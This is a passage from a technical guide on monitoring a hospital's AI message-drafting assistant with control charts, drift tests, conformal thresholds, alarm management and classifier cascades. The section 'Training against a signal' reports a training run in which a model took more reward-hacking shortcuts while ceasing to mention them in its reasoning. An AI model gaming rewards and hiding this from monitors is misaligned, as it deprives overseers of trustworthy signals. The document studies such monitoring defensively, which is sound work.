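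The formula assumes that the chance of a flag is the same every day, but patients may send different kinds of messages on Mondays and at weekends. If this made the underlying flag rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, or 40 flags, the chart would raise a false alarm about one day in five. More drafts would lead to more false alarms, because the limits would narrow relative to the count while the underlying rate varied as much as before.

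The hospital can solve this by treating each day's flag rate as a single measurement and calculating the standard deviation from the daily rates in the set-up phase. The standard deviation would be about 44 flags, which would put the limits at roughly 245 and 511. The rise to 556 flags would still usually cause an alarm on the first day.

### Adjusting for case mix

The assistant's overall error rate can rise because it receives more messages that are hard to answer. Suppose 0.5% of its drafts about routine matters are bad, compared with 3% of its drafts about medication. If 20% of messages concern medication, the overall error rate is 1%. If that share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 1.5%, although the assistant is no worse at answering either kind of message.

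Charts of surgical results have the same problem, because a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths than an equally skilled colleague. A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each result with the risk predicted for that patient before the operation. If p is the predicted probability of a bad result and R is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect, the steps are

- for a bad result, ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))
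- for a good result, −ln(1 − p + Rp).

With R = 2, a sound draft lowers the hospital's sum by 0.005 if it is about a routine matter and by 0.030 if it is about medication. A bad draft raises the sum by 0.688 for a routine matter and by 0.664 for medication. These weights account for the higher error rate expected in drafts about medication, so a change in the mix of messages no longer makes the sum rise steadily.

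To use this chart, the hospital needs a reliable prediction for each type of message. Two months of audits would include only about 120 bad drafts, enough for a few broad categories but not for dozens of drugs. The hospital should also keep the unadjusted chart. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5% because more messages are about medication, patients receive 100 more bad drafts a day. The assistant hasn't changed, but the hospital may still want staff to answer more of the medication messages themselves.

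### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If the hospital tested each day's audits separately at the 5% level, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it and whenever they stop. One example is the ratio that e-valuator computes while a model is writing an answer.

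The idea comes from betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected total is never above 1, however they bet and whenever they choose to stop, so the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

A change can happen at any time, so Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bet at every observation. One version of their method adds up the money from all the bets:

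Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

For the hospital, L is 2 for a bad draft (0.02/0.01) and 0.99 for a sound one (0.98/0.99). The chart raises an alarm when M reaches 10,000. Each audit adds a new stake of 1 unit, so before a change the expected value of M can't exceed the expected number of audits. Since M is at least 10,000 at an alarm, the average number of audits before a false alarm is also at least 10,000.

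The CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 is equivalent to tracking only the most successful bet. Adding the bets together reaches the same threshold sooner, so Shin and colleagues recommend it. If exactly 1% of drafts are bad and the results are independent, the summed chart's average run length is at least 10,000 audits and at most about 20,000, because one bad draft can at most roughly double the total. The summed chart gives the hospital this proven limit on false alarms and would detect a rise to 2% after roughly 850 audits, or a little over four days, which is sooner than the 9.21 CUSUM would.

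The method also needs fewer assumptions about normal behaviour. Shin and colleagues tested it on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too irregularly for a standard statistical model. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before the change. Set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

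The hospital could similarly set p₀ to the highest error rate it considers normal, such as 1.2%, instead of estimating the exact rate. The guarantee would hold even if the true rate varied below that level. But it requires the chance of a bad draft to stay below p₀ *given all earlier results*. If errors cluster, so that the chance rises to 10.9% after a bad draft, the guarantee fails. The hospital also still needs to sample its audits randomly.

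### Treating a deployed language model as a monitored process

The statistician Yao Xie argues for applying these methods to language models in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (June 2026). Xie proposes treating a deployed model as a process that unfolds over time, instead of judging each question and answer separately. Each reply can affect the user's next message, and the model and the documents, tools and rules around it can all change.

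An operator scores each completed interaction and chooses a reference regime, a period that represents normal behaviour. The operator then uses a control chart to detect any lasting departure from that behaviour. The score could measure how often people correct the model, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or how many errors it makes for one group of users. The hospital, for example, could chart how often nurses rewrite flagged drafts. Xie also cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or drift.

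The argument is persuasive because the hospital's problem closely resembles the one control charts already solve. But Xie's short discussion article reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence of how quickly such charts detect real model updates or how many false alarms they raise. The mathematics is well established, but it is less clear whether operators can find scores that track the errors they care about and don't require too much human work.

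Xie recommends connecting the charts to the thresholds, which the hospital could do immediately. If a chart detects a change, new drafts may no longer resemble the calibration set, so the hospital should stop relying on the false alarm guarantee for individual drafts until clinicians have graded enough new ones to check the threshold. In the meantime, the hospital could send more drafts to nurses or, if a model update caused the change, return to the previous version.

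## Recalibrating when normal behaviour drifts

Thresholds and control charts depend on a record of normal behaviour. When that behaviour drifts, the hospital can keep the old record and risk false alarms, or replace it and risk accepting a fault as normal.

### What can drift

| What changes | Example | Does the hospital know in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and their questions | Patients start asking about a new heart drug | Seldom, apart from seasons and planned campaigns |
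| The model | The supplier releases a new version | Only if the supplier gives notice |
| The prompt | Staff tell the assistant to write shorter replies | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | The pharmacy revises its dosing guide | Yes, if the hospital maintains them |
| Tools | The laboratory system reports results in a different unit | Usually |
| The verifier | Its supplier updates it | Only if the supplier gives notice |

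The hospital should recalibrate before any change it knows about in advance, rather than wait for a chart to detect the change. If staff plan to change the prompt, for example, they can first run the new prompt on a copy of recent messages, have clinicians grade the drafts, and set the new threshold. The hospital's contracts should require notice of model and verifier updates and continued access to the old versions for a while.

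Changes in patients' questions are harder to plan for. Xie notes that users also adapt to earlier responses. For example, patients who get good answers about appointments may start asking about symptoms.

A model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to two small models at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model choose its most likely next token every time. The ratio of different answers to runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, or about seven different answers in 30 runs, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. Nicholson compared wording rather than meaning, so many of these differences may be harmless. Before comparing two versions of the assistant, the hospital should run the old version repeatedly on the same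 prompts to learn how much its answers normally vary.

### A fixed baseline or a moving one

A control chart can keep the limits from its set-up phase (a fixed baseline) or recalculate them from the most recent measurements (a moving baseline). *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two on simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another.

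In the main simulations, five agents based on GPT-4o-mini each had a memory of questions and answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, and agents could learn most of the new answers only by asking other agents. A Shewhart chart tracked a single number that summarised the whole group's answers at each step.

The fixed limits were based on steps 100 to 300. As the agents continued to learn, the number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. Limits based on the previous 200 steps followed the drift and avoided these alarms.

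The researchers then made one agent start giving bad answers. The moving chart raised alarms when the change was abrupt. When the change was gradual, the chart's limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed lower.

Helm and colleagues conclude that monitors with fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while those with moving baselines can adjust to slow degradation and miss it. They prove the second weakness for a moving chart, but the proof assumes, among other things, that normal measurements are independent and stable, which is not true in their own simulations. They also conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary.

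An abrupt change can also become part of a moving baseline. Suppose the hospital's flag chart takes its baseline from the last 30 days, and the share of bad drafts doubles. If nobody acts on an alarm within 30 days, the baseline will come entirely from the period with the higher rate, and the chance of an alarm will fall back to the ordinary false alarm rate. A CUSUM has the same problem if its baseline follows recent data.

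The choice of baseline should therefore depend on what the chart measures. Helm and colleagues charted how answers changed, so learning and degradation could look alike. The hospital's audit chart counts bad drafts, and an assistant that learns something useful shouldn't produce more of them. The hospital should keep a fixed baseline for the audit chart and use a moving one only for the flag chart, which reacts to many harmless changes. This makes the trade-off less severe, but it doesn't disprove the conjecture, since clinicians can overlook errors too.

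### Adjusting the threshold after each graded draft

Adaptive conformal inference applies a similar idea to the threshold for single drafts. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for ranges that should contain a future value, but it can also control false alarms. After each graded sound draft, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target false alarm rate, and αₜ is the working budget, which the monitor uses to set its current threshold from the calibration set. The value of errₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged the sound draft and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much each result changes the budget. A false alarm reduces the budget, which raises the threshold, while each correct pass increases the budget slightly.

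Suppose the hospital has 2,000 sound calibration drafts, a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used.

| Graded sound draft | Working budget before | Calibration drafts that may exceed the threshold | Monitor's decision | Working budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | 19 | Flags it | 0.505% |
| 2 | 0.505% | 9 | Passes it | 0.510% |
| 3 | 0.510% | 9 | Flags it | 0.015% |

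Two false alarms have almost used up the budget. With 2,000 calibration drafts, no threshold can meet a budget below 0.05%, so the monitor would flag nothing until clinicians had graded seven more sound drafts. Gibbs and Candès used a 10% target in their stock market experiment, where one error reduced the budget by less than a twentieth. At the hospital's 1% target, a step size of 0.0005 would make the reduction proportionally similar.

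In that experiment, they predicted ranges for the daily volatility of share prices. A method with a fixed budget sometimes fell far short of the 90% target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks they examined.

The method has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the data change. After T graded sound drafts, the average false alarm rate differs from the target by at most

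(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a step size of 0.005, this is 199/T. The hospital would need 19,900 graded sound drafts, or about 100 days of audits, to guarantee an average within one percentage point of its target. With the smaller step size, it would need about 1,000 days. Results will usually be better than this worst case, but the guarantee doesn't help the hospital much.

The guarantee also covers only the average over time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A monitor with no false alarms for 19 days and a 20% false alarm rate on the 20th would average 1%.

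The guarantee also does not limit how many bad drafts the monitor misses. If a model update makes good drafts look more suspicious, the method raises the threshold until false alarms return to 1%, and the monitor then misses more bad drafts. The hospital should therefore chart the working budget, because a large shift suggests that the score has changed.

### Late and missing labels

Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome is known before the next prediction. That is realistic for share prices, but the hospital grades only 200 of its 20,000 daily drafts. If the grades arrive a week late, the monitor will process 140,000 drafts before the first correction.

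When a draft has no grade, the monitor can skip the update. The guarantee then covers only the graded drafts. It extends to the ungraded drafts only if the hospital chose at random which drafts to grade, and even then only approximately.

Using grades only from flagged drafts would be much worse. Every sound draft in that group is a false alarm, so errₜ would always be 1. The working budget would fall after every update until the monitor stopped flagging anything.

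The hospital could apply the updates from its random audits once a day, with the smaller step size, and keep the working budget between 0.5% and 2%. If the budget reaches either limit, staff should investigate and recalibrate. These limits invalidate the long-run guarantee, but they prevent a run of unusual grades from switching off the monitor.

### Drift tests that need no labels

Grades are scarce, so the hospital also needs tests that work without them. Helm and colleagues' chart is one example. It uses a fixed set of M questions and collects several answers to each. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the program averages the lists for each question. The distance between an agent's behaviour at times s and t is

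D = (1/M)‖Xₜ − Xₛ‖,

where X contains the averages for all the questions, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

The hospital could send the assistant the same 100 patient messages every night and collect ten drafts for each. This would add 1,000 drafts a day, or 5% of its normal volume. If the distance between a night's drafts and the baseline is larger than the usual distance between two ordinary nights, something in the system has probably changed. A change in patients' questions can't be the cause, because the test messages stay the same.

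The unusual-input test described earlier can also detect changes in what patients ask. It gives each message a p-value, and if nothing has changed, about 200 messages a day should have p-values below 1%. A rise to 600 would show that patients' messages no longer resemble the calibration set.

However, a shift in inputs doesn't necessarily mean more errors. In the earlier example, drafts about medication were six times as likely to be bad as the rest. If their share rises from 20% to 30%, bad drafts increase from 200 to 250 a day. If it falls to 10% instead, they decrease to 150. A test that measures only the size of the shift would give the same result in both cases.

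Errors can also increase while the assistant's behaviour stays the same. In one of Helm and colleagues' simulations, agents kept their first answer to each question instead of updating it. Their behaviour soon stopped changing, so there was no drift for a chart to detect, but their accuracy on questions whose correct answers changed fell to about 20%. The hospital's assistant could keep recommending an old dose after doctors adopt a new guideline.

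An alarm from a label-free test should therefore lead to extra audits, not an automatic threshold change. Regular audits should continue even when the test raises no alarm.

### Monitors that go stale after an update

A probe depends on one model's activations, so it can stop working when the model's weights change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes, making 2,520 comparisons.

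Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only about 1% to 3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of comparisons. In about one in seven, AUROC dropped below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. Across all the updates, probes for private information had large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with only 8% for probes for requests the model should refuse.

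A small fall in AUROC can mask a much larger fall in the detection rate at a strict threshold. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. The hospital allows a false alarm rate of up to 1%, so it should check detection at that rate after every update.

The information these probes need usually survives fine-tuning but moves to a different direction in the activations. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculated a transformation that mapped the new activations onto the old ones, and applied the original probe to the transformed activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The method requires the old model, which is another reason to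 keep it available.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid dependence on one model's coordinates. They describe each example by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference examples:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖)),

where u and v are the two lists of activations. A probe trained on these angles can work on another model once that model has processed the same references, without new labels. It also holds up better than an ordinary probe when a model is updated.

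On average, probes transferred between models kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, measured as AUROC above 0.5. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they kept only about 58%, as average AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. A hospital that transfers a probe still has to grade new drafts to find out how well the probe works.

These experiments don't measure how quickly verifiers become outdated. A verifier takes text as input, so a change in the assistant's activations doesn't affect it directly. But a new assistant may write differently or make errors that were absent from the verifier's training data. Replacing the verifier is also risky, because Kramár and colleagues found that a larger judge isn't necessarily better.

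### Training against a signal

A monitor can also lose its signal because developers train the model against it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google examined a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning, and looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

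During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

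A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have detected at most 88.8% of them at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. Anyone tracking only those mentions would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the problem grew. These figures come from one small training run, not a production model, so the exact values may not apply elsewhere.

The hospital could cause the same problem by fine-tuning its assistant to get lower scores from the verifier. The assistant might write better drafts, or it might learn to phrase bad ones in ways the verifier accepts. The hospital should not train the assistant on its own verifier's scores, and it should ask its supplier whether the supplier trains on similar signals. After any such training, a fall in flags is not evidence of fewer errors until random audits confirm that errors have fallen.

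### A recalibration procedure

The hospital should start a recalibration when any of these happens:

- Staff or a supplier plan to change the model, prompt, documents, tools or verifier.
- A control chart or label-free test raises an alarm, and staff find a lasting change.
- The working budget reaches 0.5% or 2%.
- Three months pass without a recalibration.

To find the source of an unexpected change, the hospital needs a frozen reference set, such as 500 graded drafts and the patient messages, records and other documents used to write them. Staff first have the verifier rescore the old drafts, then have the assistant write new ones from the same material.

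| Scores of the old drafts | New drafts from the same material | Recent patient messages | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Similar | Similar | The verifier |
| Similar | Changed | Similar | The model, prompt or tools |
| Similar | Similar | Changed | Patients' questions |

Several sources can change at once, and "similar" has to allow for the variation Nicholson measured. This test won't detect changes in the live documents because the reference set contains frozen copies, so staff should repeat the test with the current documents. Clinicians should review the old grades once a year, because a new guideline can make a formerly sound draft dangerous. The hospital should keep the original set alongside any revised version and never use either for training.

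Clinicians then grade a random sample of new drafts. At three minutes each, grading the minimum of 299 sound drafts takes about 15 hours. A sample of 2,000 takes about 100 hours but allows a more useful threshold. Even the larger sample would contain only about 20 bad drafts, fewer than the 29 needed to check the miss budget. For a planned change, clinicians should finish this work before the switch.

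The hospital should run a slow chart with the original baseline alongside the adaptive one. Suppose a gradual decline raises the daily flag count, usually 378, by one more flag each day. With the original limits of 245 and 511, the slow chart would probably raise an alarm within about two months, because ordinary daily variation would push a count over the upper limit well before the average reached it. The audit chart should also keep its original error rate of 1%, so that recalibrating the verifier doesn't change how many bad drafts count as normal.

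A clinician responsible for patient safety should approve each new baseline. The request should explain what changed and give the audited error rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate before and after. The clinician should compare these figures with the original baseline as well as the previous one. If seven successive approvals each accepted a 10% increase in the error rate, the assistant would produce almost twice as many bad drafts as when it started.

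## Reducing nuisance alarms

A monitor that exactly met the hospital's specification would raise 378 alarms a day, 198 of them on sound drafts. Nurses who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged drafts may start approving them without much thought, including the dangerous ones. Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have written standards for dealing with it.

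### How many alarms a person can handle

In July 1994, explosions and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports that 275 alarms were active in the last 11 minutes, and that 87% of them were high priority.

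Three related documents now guide alarm design. EEMUA, an association of engineering companies, first issued Publication 191 in 1999, and *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. The International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it into IEC 62682. The second edition of IEC 62682 is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

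HSE's version of the basic principle is that every alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time to carry it out. A signal that requires no response should be logged instead of raised as an alarm. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which report an emergency that doesn't exist, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they go off regardless of context. An alarm for low flow in a pipe that staff have shut for repairs is a nuisance alarm, even though the flow really is low.

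The standards also give target figures. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), collects them.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
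| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

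If the hospital's nurses work through the 378 alarms in a ten-hour day, they face 6.3 every ten minutes. A nurse who spends three minutes on each can review about three in ten minutes, so the hospital needs at least two nurses who do nothing else, and more on busy mornings. The plant targets don't apply directly, because a nurse doesn't have to wait for a process to recover. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures.

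Designers can set a monitor's threshold according to how many alarms staff can handle. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) does this for industrial detectors. At 2,880 decisions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 3 false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. Blakely also found that a detector's alarm rate on a simulator did not predict its rate at a real plant. A hospital should therefore count the alarms on its own messages before deciding how many nurses it needs to handle them.

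### Deadbands and delays

Some nuisance alarms come from a measurement that hovers around its threshold. Suppose a tank has an alarm at 80°C and successive readings are 79.8, 80.2, 79.9, 80.1, 79.7 and 80.3. The temperature has barely changed, but it has risen above the threshold three times and raised three alarms. A deadband prevents this by clearing the alarm at a lower level than the one that raises it. *OperAItor* (2026) uses one for a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm starts at a limit L and clears only when the reading falls below L − h. With h at 3°C, the six tank readings would raise one alarm, which would stay on until the tank cooled below 77°C.

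An on-delay makes the monitor wait until several successive readings exceed the threshold. Suppose noise pushes 5% of normal readings over it. If the readings are independent, the probability that any given three in a row all exceed it is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

The mean number of readings before an alarm is

N = (1 − pᵐ) / ((1 − p)pᵐ),

where p is the probability that one reading exceeds the threshold and m is the number of successive readings required.

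| Condition | Readings over the threshold | Mean readings before an alarm, no delay | With three in a row required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 5% | 20 | 8,420 |
| Small fault | 50% | 2 | 14 |
| Larger fault | 90% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Severe fault | 100% | 1 | 3 |

With one reading a minute, the delay increases the time between false alarms from 20 minutes to almost six days. It postpones detection by only two readings for a severe fault but by 12 for a small one.

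The improvement depends heavily on the readings being independent. If a reading that follows an exceedance has a 50% chance of also exceeding the threshold, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80, which is 100 times the 1 in 8,000 for independent readings.

An off-delay keeps an alarm active for a set time after the reading returns to normal, so a brief dip doesn't produce a second alarm. A counter tolerates occasional normal readings better than an on-delay, which starts again after a single one. *Finite-Horizon Reliability-Oriented Synthesis of Cumulative Up/Down-Counter Fault-Confirmation Monitors* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a counter that adds X for each reading outside the limits, subtracts Y for each normal one without going below zero, and confirms a fault when the total reaches H. It works much like a coarse CUSUM.

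Yuan and colleagues calculated settings for an aircraft position sensor that keep the probability of a false confirmation over a fixed period to at most 1 in a billion, and that of a miss to at most 1 in a million. The counter that met both targets had the shortest delay of the methods they compared. They checked it on 558,001 real measurements from a healthy aircraft, far too few to test a probability of 1 in a billion. That figure therefore depends on their model, which assumes independent readings.

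### Grouping, suppression and shelving

One fault can also set off many different alarms. *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* explains that a failure in one part of a plant can spread through connected equipment and raise alarms in each part. Engineers can group these alarms and point the operator to the first one, which may be closest to the cause. If the hospital's laboratory system starts reporting results in a different unit, the verifier might flag 60 drafts within an hour. Technical staff would need only one grouped alarm to learn of the fault, but nurses would still have to check all 60 drafts because each could harm a different patient.

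Suppression by operating state turns off an alarm when it has no meaning, as with the low-flow alarm while the pipe is shut. The hospital could do this in the weeks after a model update. If nurses already read every draft about medication during that time, a separate alarm on those drafts only interrupts them. The monitor should still record the scores, since the hospital needs them for recalibration.

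Shelving lets an operator silence one troublesome alarm for a limited time. The time limit matters because operators may forget that an alarm is silenced. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) describes a particle accelerator where operators had to remember which alarms they had bypassed, and some kept personal lists. One operator forgot about a bypassed alarm until something irregular appeared in the system. According to the guide, such a mistake can cause minor delays or, in extreme cases, a beam failure.

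If the verifier keeps misreading the name of a new drug, the hospital should send a fixed message about that drug until someone corrects the verifier. Nurses may want to shelve the alarms instead, but then the drafts that trigger them would go out unchecked.

### Alarms at the hospital bedside

In hospitals, too many alarms cause alarm fatigue, which the international standard for medical alarms describes as a desensitisation that leads to a delayed, inadequate, inappropriate or absent response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms require any action. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older study in which Lawless had staff in a children's intensive care unit classify every alarm for a week. Of 2,176 alarms, 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment,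 and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

Many of these alarms come from pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and react to movement. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) replayed recordings from 962 patients under different settings. With an alarm threshold of 90% oxygen and a 15-second delay, 71% of the episodes that raised an alarm ended within 60 seconds of their start. Lowering the threshold to 88% and lengthening the delay to 25 seconds cut the number of alarms by 62%. At every setting, a tenth of the patients accounted for more than half of the alarms, so adjusting the settings for each patient could also help.

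A replay can't show whether patients would have come to harm while an alarm was delayed. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* gives similar estimates but calls them hypothetical maximums, because its data don't show which patients would have got worse.

Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska (2019), in *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, tested the change on 21 newborns whose ventilators adjusted the oxygen supply automatically. They switched each baby between a strict and a loose alarm setting every 24 hours, starting in random order. The loose setting had limits two percentage points wider than the strict one and a delay of 90 seconds instead of 30. With the loose setting, the median number of oxygen alarms fell from 5.2 to 1.6 an hour, with no significant difference in the time babies spent at dangerously high or low oxygen.

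The trial is good evidence that most of the extra alarms were unnecessary, but it was small and staff knew which setting was in use. Eleven of the 14 episodes of high oxygen that lasted three minutes or more occurred under the loose setting. The ventilator was also correcting the oxygen during the alarm delay, but nothing would correct a wrong dose in an AI-written draft while an alarm was delayed.

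### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts are more like the hospital's monitor, because a statistical model produces them and clinicians must judge whether each one is right. A widely used model from the software company Epic scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites an early study of admitted patients in which the first version detected 33% of cases with a precision of 12%. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

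*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. With the threshold set to detect 60% of cases, precision was still only 13% to 26%. The threshold needed to detect that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, although each site had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get a very different number of alerts.

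The results look worse when each score is evaluated separately instead of each visit as a whole. By that measure, clinicians would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same pattern in another hospital population. Precision was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

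Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one. It substantially reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. The hospital could similarly allow only one alarm per conversation. This would save its nurses some work, but the alarms would be no more likely to be right.

Too many false alerts can also make clinicians distrust a later, better system. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where clinicians had stopped engaging with an earlier alert because it produced so many false alerts. The team set the replacement's threshold to avoid alert fatigue, and accepted a detection rate of 76% instead of the planned 80%.

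### A bad reply happens only once

Delaying an alarm works for oxygen levels and tank temperatures because a real fault persists while most noise passes. But a bad draft appears only once, and the next draft usually answers a different patient. The verifier flags 1.89% of all drafts, so three flags in a row would be rare. If the hospital waited for three in a row before raising an alarm, about 99.9% of bad drafts would go out without one, even if the verifier flagged 90% of them.

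Scoring the same draft three times doesn't solve this, because the verifier will probably repeat its mistake.

On-delays suit faults that last for several outputs. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) studies business processes, such as handling a customer's case, and describes a rule that raises an alarm only if the predicted risk stays above the threshold for several consecutive events. The same rule could work for an AI agent that follows a mistaken plan through many steps, as long as no single step does irreversible damage. Deadbands also work for stream-level alarms. The hospital's flag chart could raise an alarm above 511 flags a day and clear it only below 450. The hospital's CUSUM needs no extra delay because it already accumulates evidence before raising an alarm.

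### A second check on flagged drafts

A monitor can confirm a suspicious score on a single draft by running a different, more accurate check, which serves the same purpose as waiting for another reading. In a two-stage cascade, the first check uses little compute and scores every draft. It escalates suspicious drafts to the more accurate check, which decides whether to raise an alarm. The first check can have a low threshold, since its false alarms only use some extra compute.

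Let d₁ be the share of bad drafts that the first check escalates, and d₂ the share of those escalated bad drafts that the second check flags. Let f₁ and f₂ be the corresponding shares for sound drafts. Then

detection rate = d₁ × d₂

false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

cost per draft = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of all drafts escalated.

Suppose each of the hospital's checks catches 95% of the bad drafts it receives and flags 10% of the sound ones.

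| Per day | Bad drafts | Sound drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the assistant | 200 | 19,800 |
| Escalated by the first check | 190 | 1,980 |
| Flagged by the second check | About 180 | 198 |

Either check alone would raise 1,980 false alarms a day, far more than the hospital's specification allows, but the two together just meet it. If the second check costs ten times as much as the first, the cascade costs about a fifth as much as running the second check on every draft.

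The second check cannot catch a bad draft that the first one passed. If the first check missed 30 bad drafts a day, even a perfect second check would leave the hospital above its limit of 20. The hospital should therefore set the first check's threshold based on how many misses it can accept, and use the second check to remove false alarms.

The example's value for f₂ is also optimistic. When one model flags a sound draft, another may flag it too, so the second check could easily flag 30% of the escalated sound drafts, which would give 594 false alarms a day. The hospital has to measure d₂ and f₂ on escalated drafts, not ordinary ones. The checks should also use different information where possible. For example, the second could use the pharmacy's dispensing log.

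### Anthropic's production cascade

Anthropic published a large-scale example in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that stops its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their raw scores:

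final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, which acts as an on-delay within a single reply. Smoothing works better for detecting harmful instructions that run to many sentences than for detecting a single wrong digit in a dose.

The researchers compared four systems. The computing figures are relative to the previous system's overhead, not to the cost of running Claude itself.

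| System | Computing overhead | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier on everything | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
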